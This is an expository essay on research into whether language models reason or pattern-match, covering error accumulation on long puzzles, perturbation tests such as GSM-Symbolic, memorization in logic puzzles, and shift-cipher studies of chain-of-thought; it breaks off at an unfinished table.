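If a model has the same 1% chance of error (p) at every step, its accuracy is 61% at 50 steps, 37% at 100 and 13% at 200. The same arithmetic applies to Zhou and colleagues' exercise of ten additions.

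On the Tower of Hanoi, the same error rate makes accuracy drop sharply as disks are added, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Accuracy is 73% with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. The sharp drop is therefore no evidence of a sudden change in how the model works.

A solver with a perfect method and a small error rate can also fail abruptly as problems grow, which some researchers have overlooked. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) expect real algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly. When they find abrupt drops, they infer that models rely on brittle heuristics. Their criterion would class this solver as a pattern matcher, even though they use the formula above to explain why accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi should collapse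 sharply.

The formula also leaves out the chance that a model repairs its errors. Dziri and colleagues proved a version for repeated steps in which a model goes wrong with probability ε at each step and recovers from an earlier error with probability at most s. Over a long problem, its chance of being right can't stay above s/(s + ε). If ε is 1% and s is 0.1%, that ceiling is 9%. They assumed that recovery happens only by luck, which makes s tiny and the long-run accuracy close to zero. But a model that checked its work could still solve long problems. If it had a 9% chance of repairing an error at each step, with ε still at 1%, the ceiling would be 90%.

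### A curve with two parameters

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, collected enough data to test such formulas and found that (1 − p)ⁿ fits badly, because accuracy stays close to 100% for longer than the formula predicts. They instead propose an account based on attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each earlier token gets when a network produces the next one.

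When adding two long numbers, a network should attend at each step only to one digit from each number and to the carry. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that it also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and that these small errors add up over a long problem. The network finishes each step by choosing the token closest to its internal result, so it still chooses the right token when the error is small, but an error above a certain threshold produces a wrong one.

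To turn this into a formula, they describe the largest error in a problem as a sum of q random parts, each following a bell curve centered on zero. Roughly speaking, q is the number of plausible wrong tokens. The typical size of the parts grows with the length of the problem, c, in proportion to c^α. If the small attention errors are independent they partly cancel, and α is ½. If they reinforce one another, α is 1. A noise rate, r, compares the size of the errors with the threshold. The chance that the largest error stays below the threshold is

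accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc^(2α))) / Γ(q/2)

Here γ(s, x) is the integral of t^(s−1)e^(−t) from 0 to x, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. Raju and Netrapalli fix α at 1, which leaves two parameters, r and q, to fit to the data.

With q = 2, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A larger q makes the drop steeper.

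| Length | (1 − p)ⁿ with p = 1% | q = 2, r = 0.0001 | q = 14, r = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 98% | 100% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 55% |
| 150 | 22% | 36% | 4% |
| 200 | 13% | 22% | 0.2% |

The values of q and r in the last column almost exactly match those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a task in which it repeatedly multiplied a number by an entry from one list and added an entry from another. Anyone who tested it only at lengths of 50 and 200 would report a complete collapse, even though the curve is smooth throughout. The parameters are much like difficulty and discrimination in item response theory, since r sets where the drop comes and q sets how steep it is.

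For very long problems, the formula predicts a slower decline in accuracy than (1 − p)ⁿ does. When x is small, e^(−t) is close to 1 over the whole range of the integral, so γ(s, x) is approximately x^s/s. Substituting s = q/2 and x = q/(2rc^(2α)) makes accuracy proportional to c^(−αq). (The main text gives the exponent as −2αq, but the formula implies −αq, as does the paper's appendix.) With q = 2 and α = 1, doubling the length of an already very long problem divides accuracy by four. Under (1 − p)ⁿ, doubling the length squares the accuracy, so 13% becomes less than 2%.

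Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, with about 200,000 prompts across Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Four tasks were arithmetic: ordinary addition, addition by a prescribed method, binary addition, and multiplication of 7,869 by longer and longer numbers. The other four were reversing a list, the repeated multiply-and-add task, the largest-sum problem that Dziri and colleagues used, and the Tower of Hanoi.

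Their version of the Tower of Hanoi always had ten disks, and they varied only how many of the opening moves the model had to list. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized solution would be useless, and supplied a rule that gives each move directly from its number in the sequence. The models only had to apply the rule, but accuracy still fell as the list of moves got longer, following the curve that the formula describes.

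The formula fit well in almost every case. It somewhat overestimated Flash's accuracy at reversing short lists, and it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically as the numbers got longer. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it split the numbers into digits and add them by a fixed procedure, its accuracy followed the curve. This supports their explanation, and the failure on ordinary addition shows that the formula can't fit every pattern of results.

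They also tried to reduce the errors by labeling each digit with its place, which should help if the model attends to the wrong digits. They had Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that 34 becomes 3x + 4, then multiply the polynomials and convert the result back. With this prompt, Flash did better than Pro did with the ordinary one. The fitted noise rate fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, which moves the drop in accuracy to numbers about 2.4 times as long. But the new prompt also spelled out the calculation in more detail, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

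A good fit undermines one argument from the Apple results. If slips alone can produce a steep fall in accuracy, even when the prompt includes the algorithm, then the fall does not show that the model lacks a method or loses it once problems reach a certain length.

The fit does not show that the models have a method, though. Raju and Netrapalli measured only answers, not attention. Setting α to ½ fits the data as well as setting it to 1, so we can't even tell from the curves whether the supposed attention errors reinforce one another. Heuristics that gradually became less reliable with length might also produce similar curves. A model that executes a method noisily differs from one that has no method in its individual steps. If the execution is noisy, the slips should be scattered randomly over the problem, and redoing a step a few times should expose them.

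### Steps that go wrong repeatedly

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave reasoning models a correct strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time. Su and colleagues had shown their models the whole history of the game. In *LEAD*, each request contained only the instructions and the current position, so earlier text could not interfere with the next move. Asking for single moves this way generally worked better than asking for the whole solution at once.

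On the Tower of Hanoi, the errors looked like slips. With up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini erred at most 8% of the time at any step. Taking a majority vote among several attempts removes most errors like these. If each of five independent attempts has an 8% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than 0.5% of the time.

In Checker Jumping, by contrast, the models were almost never wrong on most steps, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few hard steps in the larger puzzles. Voting makes errors on such a step more likely. If each attempt has a 60% chance of making the same mistake, a majority of five attempts will make it 68% of the time. With one such step, a single run can succeed at most 40% of the time, however reliable the other steps are, so a formula with one error rate for all steps can't describe these results.

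The hard steps differed from model to model, so they are not just the steps that any solver would find difficult. A model that is usually wrong at one position and right at nearly all the others isn't making random errors at that position, and it can hardly lack a method altogether. It seems to have a method that fails in particular places, much as Bhatia's puzzle model played well from scrambled boards and failed on a nearly finished one.

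Some of these errors can be prevented. Asking for the next eight moves instead of one made the models more accurate on the hardest steps, possibly because a wrong move causes trouble a few moves later. Pushkin and Abbé combined this with voting wherever repeated attempts disagreed. With both methods, o4-mini solved Checker Jumping with 13 checkers a side, a puzzle of 195 moves, in 76% of runs. GPT-5.2 managed 17 a side, or 323 moves, in 80% of runs. In the Apple experiments, DeepSeek-R1 had collapsed on a puzzle of 24 moves. The comparison isn't fair, because Pushkin and Abbé used newer models and a better strategy, and an outside program kept track of the position and counted the votes. Still, the models could evidently produce the right moves for much longer puzzles than they solved unaided.

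### Do newer models still collapse?

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results came from a quirk in how older models were trained. He said that the experiments would be worth repeating and that models from GPT-5.5 on no longer have the problem, but he gave no scores or puzzle sizes.

Retests from 2026 do find collapses in accuracy, but in slightly older OpenAI models. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles such as Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and the Tower of Hanoi. They report that accuracy often fell by more than 50 percentage points once a puzzle passed a certain size.

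*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports GPT-5's results on 21 logic puzzles, each at four levels of difficulty with five attempts per level. On at least nine of the puzzles, GPT-5 succeeded on all five attempts at the trivial level and none at the hard level.

The fall in effort appears there too, but not on every puzzle. On Dominosa, a puzzle about finding dominoes in a grid of numbers, GPT-5 solved all five puzzles of normal difficulty using about 40,000 tokens each. On the hard ones it used about 22,000 and solved none. On Keen, an arithmetic puzzle similar to Sudoku, it used more tokens as difficulty rose, reaching about 40,000 on the hard puzzles, but still solved none of those. Puzzles that are harder for people are also not always harder for the model. On Solo, another puzzle, GPT-5 failed all five easy puzzles and solved four of the five hard ones.

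Accumulated slips don't explain why a model writes less when a puzzle gets harder. The training quirk Bubeck describes could be part of the explanation, since training affects how long a model works before it answers. The drop in accuracy is less likely than the drop in effort to disappear altogether. As long as a model leaves some errors uncorrected, it will fail on a long enough problem, and better training would move the drop to longer problems.

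Subbarao Kambhampati, who thinks the models are closer to pattern matching than to reasoning, also expects the point where they start failing to shift to longer problems. He told Quanta Magazine that the Apple team had found the models' "inference horizon", the limit on how far their training lets them follow a series of steps. In his view, newer models have extended this horizon unevenly, mostly by learning from more examples rather than by learning the algorithm. Success on longer puzzles would therefore fit both his account and Bubeck's. Researchers can also check individual moves, since a model that had learned the algorithm should have no positions where it reliably goes wrong.

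## Does success survive changes of numbers, names and wording?

A longer problem gives a model more chances to make mistakes, which makes it hard to tell a model that applies a method carelessly from one that has no method. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by changing a problem but keeping its length and solution method. For example, anyone who can work out how long Sophia needs to peel and cook 90 shrimps can do the same for Claire and 120 onions. A model that applies the method should do about equally well on both versions, while one that has only memorized the answer for Sophia will fail when the numbers change.

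Højer's ε and δ express this idea precisely. Write κ(· | x) for the model's next-token probabilities after a prompt x, and t(x) for the prompt after a change t, such as swapping one name for another, from a set T of changes that preserve the logic. The condition on ε is then

V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε_T for every change t in T

V is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose a user tells a model that all cats are mammals and that Tom is a cat, and asks whether Tom is a mammal. The model gives "yes" a probability of 95% and "no" 5%. Replacing "Tom" with "Xanthippe" changes the probabilities to 80% and 20%. The distance is (0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.15, so ε_T is at least 0.15.

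For a rule of inference r that leads from x to a conclusion y, the condition on δ is

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ_r

and it must still hold after any of the changes in T. In the example, the probability of the valid conclusion drops to 80%, so δ_r is at least 0.20.

Both measures are needed because a model that answered "yes" to everything would have an ε_T of 0 but fail whenever the valid conclusion was "no". The measures vary continuously, so neither has a natural cutoff at which a model would start to reason. Højer holds that even low values would show only that a model is stable.

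Højer doesn't calculate either measure for any real model, and doing so would be awkward. A model that writes out its working might start with "First" after one prompt and "Let's" after another, which would raise ε_T without affecting the answer. Experimenters instead usually compare the share of correct answers before and after a change.

### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind at Apple. They started from GSM8K, a popular collection of over 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They turned 100 of these problems into templates with slots for names and numbers. In the cooking problem, someone peels N₁ items a minute and sautés N₂ items in T minutes, so the time for a given total is

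total/N₁ + (total/N₂) × T

Peeling 90 shrimps at 6 a minute and sautéing them in batches of 30, at 10 minutes a batch, takes 15 + 30 = 45 minutes. Peeling 120 onions at 10 a minute and sautéing them in batches of 40, at 7 minutes a batch, takes 12 + 21 = 33 minutes. The researchers filled in each such template 50 times, producing 5,000 problems, and tested 25 models on them. They also made a version that added a clause meant to be irrelevant to each problem. The prompts included eight solved examples, and the models wrote out their working.

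| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3 mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Most models did worse on the new names and numbers, though GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Scores also varied among the 50 sets of altered problems, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were trying to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

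### Were the drops real?

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) raises the main statistical objection. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem will rarely get exactly 90 out of 100. The standard deviation of its score is √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3 points, so any score from 84 to 96 would be unremarkable. Variation among the 50 sets is therefore expected, and a small drop from the score on the single set of 100 original problems could easily be due to chance.

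When the article tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the altered problems, and one did significantly better. Two of these four results, those for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, are doubtful because the published table gives each model exactly the same score on altered problems as another version of that model, which looks like a copying error. The article found some evidence of a general decline when it compared one model from each of seven families. If there were no decline, a pattern that strong would arise by chance only 2% to 4% of the time.

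A real decline could still be due to harder arithmetic. One of the original problems involves 62 toys, but its template uses totals between 100 and 500. The ICLR Blogposts article estimated that Phi-3.5 mini would get all the sums in this problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original ones, and 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point difference is not much smaller than the 5.9-point drop in the model's overall score, though it comes from only one of the 100 templates.

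Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Eight models showed a significant change. The altered problems did contain larger numbers on average, and after the researchers accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

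They then varied the instructions to find out what was going wrong. Rewording the solved examples didn't stop Phi-2 from doing worse on the altered problems, but letting it write a short program and leave the arithmetic to a computer did. Apparently it had set up the problems correctly and then miscalculated. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the examples listed the known quantities before solving the problem, which suggests that it had been losing track of what each number referred to. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained specially for mathematics, the researchers found no explanation except that the models were repeating learned patterns. These diagnoses are guesses based on the models' behavior, and all 20 models are small and old. But if the diagnoses are right, similar drops in score had quite different causes, only some of which have much to do with reasoning.

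Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They think a reasoner should either solve a problem every time the names change or fail every time, so its success shouldn't be treated as a matter of chance. They therefore looked only at the problems that Gemma 2 9B had solved in their original form, and found that it did not always solve the renamed versions.

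This is a fair point about consistency, which can't be seen in an average score. But someone who knows a method and sometimes misapplies it is also inconsistent, so inconsistency alone doesn't show that a model has no method.

### The smaller kiwis

The ICLR Blogposts article found that the drops in accuracy after adding an irrelevant clause were statistically significant for every model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Most models improved little when they were first shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause.

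But people usually mention a detail like the small kiwis for a reason, so the model might have taken the clause as a hint not to count them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Apple hadn't released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Opus wrote new clauses for 945 of the altered problems. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and approved only 117. On the full set, scores fell by almost as much as in the Apple study. On the approved problems, they fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

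GPT-4o's drop disappeared too, so progress since 2024 can't be the whole explanation, and the clauses must matter a great deal. But the filter might also have removed some clauses that a good reasoner should ignore. For example, GPT-5.5 rejected one that gave last month's sale price. When Opus judged the clauses, it kept about 36% of them instead of 12%, and there was still no clear drop. But the stricter set has only 117 problems, so a real drop of a few points could go unnoticed.

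Not every error in the Apple study can be blamed on ambiguity either. One problem asked what Liam should pay "now" for school supplies, and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291. OpenAI's o1-preview answered $261.90 because it took 10% off the current prices, which is hard to defend as a reasonable reading of the question.

Other recent work suggests that stronger models are less easily distracted. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) changed GSM-Symbolic's 100 source problems in seven ways, each at several strengths. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the problems included distracting context. Stronger models also handled most changes of format and wording.

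### What a drop can show

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% on the original problems to 70% on altered ones, with enough problems to rule out luck. If the model had only been recalling stored answers, it would have failed nearly all the altered problems, because their answers are different. So most of its success must have come from something that carries over to new names and numbers.

A model that still succeeds when names and numbers change need not have learned a rule that always works. It could have learned to subtract whenever a problem says that some items are smaller or missing, and changing the names and numbers would not expose this shortcut. Exposing a shortcut requires a problem where it gives a different answer from the correct method, such as the kiwi problem or the question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

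Contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, can also produce the whole drop by raising the score on the original problems. Suppose a model can work out 70% of the problems and has memorized the answers to two thirds of the rest. It will score 70% + 20% = 90% on the originals and 70% on the altered versions. Another model that can work out 70% but has memorized nothing will score 70% on both. The two models are equally good at working out new problems, though only the first shows a drop.

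A small drop doesn't rule out contamination, because the altered problems may have leaked into the training data too. The main GSM-Symbolic problems have been public since 2024, so a good score on them is now weaker evidence than it was then.

A fall to chance would be much stronger evidence against a general method. For problems whose answer could be any number, chance is close to zero. But even a fall that large can have another cause. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the solved examples, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell sharply, and many of its answers were blank. Blank answers suggest trouble with the format, and we can learn little from them about whether the model could have solved the problems.

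### Memorizing and generalizing at once

In most tests, outsiders can only guess what a model saw in training. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* by training models on logic puzzles and then altering those puzzles. In the puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which.

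Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false and Bob would be a knight. But then Bob's statement would be true, which would make Ann a knight. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. Now change Bob's statement to "At least one of us is a knave". The same kind of argument shows that Ann is a knave and Bob is a knight. A model that had memorized the first answer would get the changed puzzle wrong.

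Xie and colleagues define a memorization score as

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − CR)

where CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 45 of those 90 after the change, its accuracy is 0.9, its CR is 0.5 and its score is 0.45. In other words, 45% of the puzzles are ones that it solved only in their original form. A model that solves 50 puzzles and all 50 of their changed versions scores 0. So does a model that solves nothing, which is why the score is only useful alongside the accuracy.

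The name "memorization score" is slightly misleading, because models that solve puzzles unreliably also get a high score. If a model has a 60% chance of solving any puzzle, original or changed, its score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, even if it has memorized nothing.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, from two people to eight. GPT-4o-mini got nearly all of its three-person and five-person training puzzles right. On the eight-person training puzzles, memorization scores reached about 0.5. Memorization scores were higher when the change affected the logic, as in Bob's new statement, than when it affected only the names or the order of the statements. The models had evidently memorized much of their training data.

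The models also got better at puzzles they hadn't been trained on. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the final answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none before. Random guessing would solve one in 256. There are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of that size, so the model can't have memorized them all.

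As training continued, Llama's memorization score rose, even though the model failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were changed. Both can happen because the score is that share multiplied by accuracy. Suppose accuracy on the training puzzles rises from 40% to 95%, while the share of solved puzzles that the model fails after a change falls from 70% to 50%. The memorization score rises from 0.28 to 0.475, but the share of all training puzzles that the model solves both before and after the change also rises, from 12% to 47.5%. Memorization and a more general ability can therefore grow together in the same model, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other.

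Accuracy fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the roles, so that knights always lied and knaves always told the truth. They suggest that the models associate knights with honesty and so ignored the new definition. Training on puzzles with honest knights probably strengthened that association. A model that ignored the new definition and then reasoned perfectly would get all of these puzzles wrong, because an answer that fit both definitions would require each knight's statement to be both true and false. So a score of zero here may be the result of misreading the premises, and we can't infer from it whether the model could reason from them.

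### Looking for the worst version

All these experiments altered problems more or less at random, which can hide rare failures. A model that solves 95 of every 100 versions of each problem will score about 95% on a random sample, but 0% if someone picks the worst version of every problem. Højer's ε_T is closer to a worst-case test, since a single bad rewording is enough to raise it.

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, search for the bad versions. For each template, they collect 200 of a model's correct responses and record the average activity inside the network while it writes them. They then measure how far the activity during a new response is from this collection. The distance, in a form that allows for how much the correct responses normally vary, is

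(H − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (H − μ)

Here H is a list of numbers describing the activity during the new response, μ is the average of such lists for the correct responses, and Σ describes how those lists vary around μ. The search changes one name or number at a time and keeps the versions with the largest distances.

The distance is a good guide to errors. Given one right and one wrong response by Llama 3.1 8B to GSM-Symbolic problems, the wrong one had the larger distance about 80% of the time. The figure was 74% for finance problems and 78% for engineering problems. In the examples the researchers examined, responses with small distances were mostly right, those with medium distances often contained a minor arithmetic slip, and those with large distances often went badly wrong.

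The search produced drops in accuracy up to five times larger than random changes did. A model can therefore do well on average and still regularly fail on some versions of a problem, much like the few hard steps in the Checker Jumping puzzle. This matters a lot to anyone relying on the model, but it is weaker evidence of what the model usually does, because the search picks out failures on purpose. Some of the worst versions may also be harder just because their numbers are awkward. The models tested, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 families, are well behind the best current ones, which may not show drops of the same size.

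The gradual pattern does seem likely to carry over. Accuracy declined steadily as the distance grew, even though every version of a problem had the same logic. A yes-or-no verdict on whether a model "can solve" a problem would not show this decline.

### When the sentence makes no sense

Changing what a problem is about can show whether a model follows the problem's structure or relies on what usually happens in the world. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) did this in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* with center-embedded sentences, which have clauses nested inside one another. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one nested clause, and "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed" has two. To understand the longer sentence, a reader has to match each noun with the right verb: the boy saw the dog, the dog chased the cat, and the cat meowed.

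A model could guess some of this without parsing the sentence, because dogs often chase cats and cats often meow. So the researchers also wrote sentences in which the usual associations point to the wrong answer. They gave each character's typical action to the next character, so that a doctor might patrol while a lawyer diagnoses. There were 360 sentences in all, with one to six nested clauses, and 9,720 questions about who did what and what led to what.

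Without long chains of thought, the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined steadily from about 80% on sentences with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% on sentences with six. Plausibility made little difference on average with one or two clauses, but with six the models did over 9 points better on plausible sentences than on implausible ones. The gap depended heavily on the question. For questions such as "What did the dog do?", accuracy across all levels of nesting was 78.8% on plausible sentences and 51.2% on implausible ones. For questions about the consequences of someone's involvement, accuracy was 14.8% on plausible sentences and 20.4% on implausible ones.

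Madhusudan and colleagues infer that as sentences get harder, models stop following their structure and rely on familiar associations instead. The widening gap fits that inference, but the plausible and implausible sentences also used different nouns and verbs. Some of the implausible ones contained clumsy sequences, such as "the train pedaled past whistled at taxied", which would be harder to parse even if their meaning were plausible. Swapping only the verbs within each plausible sentence would have been a cleaner test, though the researchers say it is hard to find enough suitable verbs.

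Claude depended much less on a sentence's plausibility when it reasoned in writing before answering. On the easiest questions about sentences with six nested clauses, its accuracy without a long chain of thought was 80.9% for plausible sentences and 43.0% for implausible ones. With a long chain of thought, its accuracy was 94.6% and 91.9%, so the gap shrank from 38 points to less than 3. Claude could mostly follow the structure of these sentences when it wrote more before answering, even though it had looked unable to when it wrote less. Gemini and DeepSeek also improved, but more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones.

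Writing more didn't always help. Claude's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.5% on medium-difficulty questions about implausible sentences with a single nested clause. Some of these questions only required counting the characters or things the sentence mentioned. In chains of thought that the researchers examined, Claude and DeepSeek reached the right count and then cast doubt on it.

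## How much of the work is done by the written steps?

Claude did much better on nested sentences when it wrote a long chain of thought before answering, but we can't tell why from the score alone. The model may have used each written step to work out the next one, as a person does on paper. The writing may also have helped for reasons unrelated to its meaning, for instance by letting the network do more calculation. In that case, even sensible-looking steps would be poor evidence of reasoning.

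### Shift ciphers

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tried to separate the possible causes using one very simple task, decoding shift ciphers. A shift cipher replaces each letter of a message with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. To decode FDW, one moves each letter back three places, so F becomes C, D becomes A and W becomes T.

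In this task, a difficult shift can also be a familiar one. A shift of 13 takes a lot of counting, but it is the most common shift online, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. The answer can also be any string of letters, so the researchers could compare real words such as "shrines" with nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They considered four ways a model might decode, each predicting a different pattern of accuracy.

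| How the model decodes | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Symbolic: applies the rule without error | 100% at every shift |
| Noisy: applies the rule but sometimes slips | Lower at shifts that need more counting |
| Memorizing: relies on ciphers seen in training | Much higher at 13 than at rare shifts |
| Probabilistic: favors likely-looking answers | Higher for real words than for nonsense |

The accuracy that noisy reasoning predicts depends on which way the model counts. Moving back 25 places in the alphabet is the same as moving forward one, so a model that takes the shorter route counts min(k, 26 − k) places for a shift of k. With a 1% chance of an error at each place, the chance of decoding a seven-letter word correctly is 0.99 to the power 7 × min(k, 26 − k). This is 93% at shifts of 1 and 25 and falls to a low of 40% at 13, where memorization predicts the highest accuracy.

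The researchers gave GPT-4 seven-letter strings encoded at all 25 shifts, in five groups of 100 that ranged from likely words to unlikely nonsense. Without written steps, its accuracy was zero at most shifts. When the prompt told it to decode one letter at a time and showed an example, its average accuracy rose to 32%. Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered at the highest shifts, as the noisy curve predicts, but there was also a peak at 13. Accuracy also rose with the likelihood of the answer, from 26% on the least likely strings to 70% on the most likely. Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model showed similar trends.

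GPT-4 could evidently do the arithmetic, since it was nearly perfect when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers and had it subtract the shift from each one. In another version, the prompt listed the position of every letter, and GPT-4 had to turn each letter into a number, subtract the shift, and turn the result back into a letter. It did better than when it worked with letters alone, but accuracy was still highest for a shift of 13, so working with letters brought back the influence of familiar text even when the arithmetic was spelled out.

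Using a statistical analysis, Prabhakar and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy depended on how likely the answer was, how common the shift is in online text and how many places the model had to count, each with the other two held constant. They call what GPT-4 did "probabilistic, memorization-influenced noisy reasoning", and conclude that it was neither following the rule exactly nor simply recalling answers.

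### When the answer departs from the steps

GPT-4 wrote down each decoded letter before it gave the whole word, and the researchers found that the two often didn't match. A model that has written S, T, A, Z may answer STAY, because STAY is a far more likely word. This corrects the answer if the Z was a mistake, but makes it wrong if the answer really was STAZ. The researchers' counts for two of the shifts, each out of 100 strings, show how often this happened.

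| Shift and type of answer | All written letters right | Final answer right | Right answer after a wrong letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, likely word | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| 4, unlikely string | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| 13, likely word | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| 13, unlikely string | 16 | 26 | 19 |

The written letters were right about as often for nonsense as for real words. They were right less often at 13 than at 4, as expected if GPT-4 was counting and occasionally slipping. Likelihood and familiarity mainly affected the final answer. So in these cases the steps look like noisy reasoning, and GPT-4 relied on memorization and guessing when it put the letters together.

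Another possible explanation for the peak at 13 is that GPT-4 sometimes moved letters the wrong way, which does no harm at 13 because 13 places forward and 13 places back lead to the same letter. But this can't explain the 55 right answers that followed a wrong letter. The researchers suggest that for this familiar shift, GPT-4 could also get the answer directly from the coded text. Still, these are only two of the 25 shifts, and the researchers report that final answers were generally less accurate than the written letters, the opposite of the result in three of the four rows above.

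The letters GPT-4 wrote in its steps mattered even when some were wrong. When the researchers told it to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell to about the level it had reached without steps. Seven letters with one wrong still narrow down the word a lot, whereas a row of asterisks shows only its length. Errors in the worked example that the researchers supplied made little difference, and GPT-4 did about as well when the example contained random letters or used a shift of 14 but was described as using 13. It seems to have followed the example's format but relied on its own steps for the content.

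### Later models on the same task

The test comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which found that when GPT-4 badly garbled a message encoded with a rare shift, the result was often a familiar saying or quotation. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues, the same team, tested an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. So training for reasoning had raised accuracy without removing the bias toward likely text.

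How common the shift was mattered less than before. o1 did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 when the answer was likely, but worse with 12, the rarer shift, when the answer was less likely. It also used far more tokens for a shift of 12, even on messages where its accuracy was nearly the same. The result was similar for acronyms. o1 was 100% accurate when it took the first letter of each word and 99.9% accurate when it took the second, a much rarer request, but the rarer version again took far more tokens. OpenAI concealed the chains of thought, so the researchers could see only how long they were.

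*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) tested GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. When it wrote out the letters, GPT-4o decoded 100% of English texts at a shift of 3, 80% at 6 and 68% at 9. For nonsense words, the figures were 28%, 40% and 32%. Musawi and Lu suspect that GPT-4o had memorized the coded forms of some English words. But a preference for likely answers would produce the same gap. The test also used only 25 texts of each kind.

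Their most telling result comes from a prompt that asked for a table showing what each letter becomes, followed by the coded or decoded text. GPT-4o's tables were practically always correct and contained everything it needed, but it mostly failed to use them. For English texts, its final answers were right 80% of the time at a shift of 3, 10% at 6 and 2% at 9.

### Why writing can help at all

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process the text so far through a fixed number of layers. If a model answers at once, it gets only that many rounds of calculation, however long the problem is. One example is finding a ball hidden under one of five cups after a long list of swaps. A person would follow the swaps in order, so a list twice as long would take twice as many steps. A network could use fewer rounds by working in parallel. It could combine neighboring swaps into pairs,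 then combine the pairs, and so on, which would take about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the model has layers.

A model can get around this limit by writing down where the ball is after every swap, because each new token then depends only on the last position and the next swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it writes for an input of length n.

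| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
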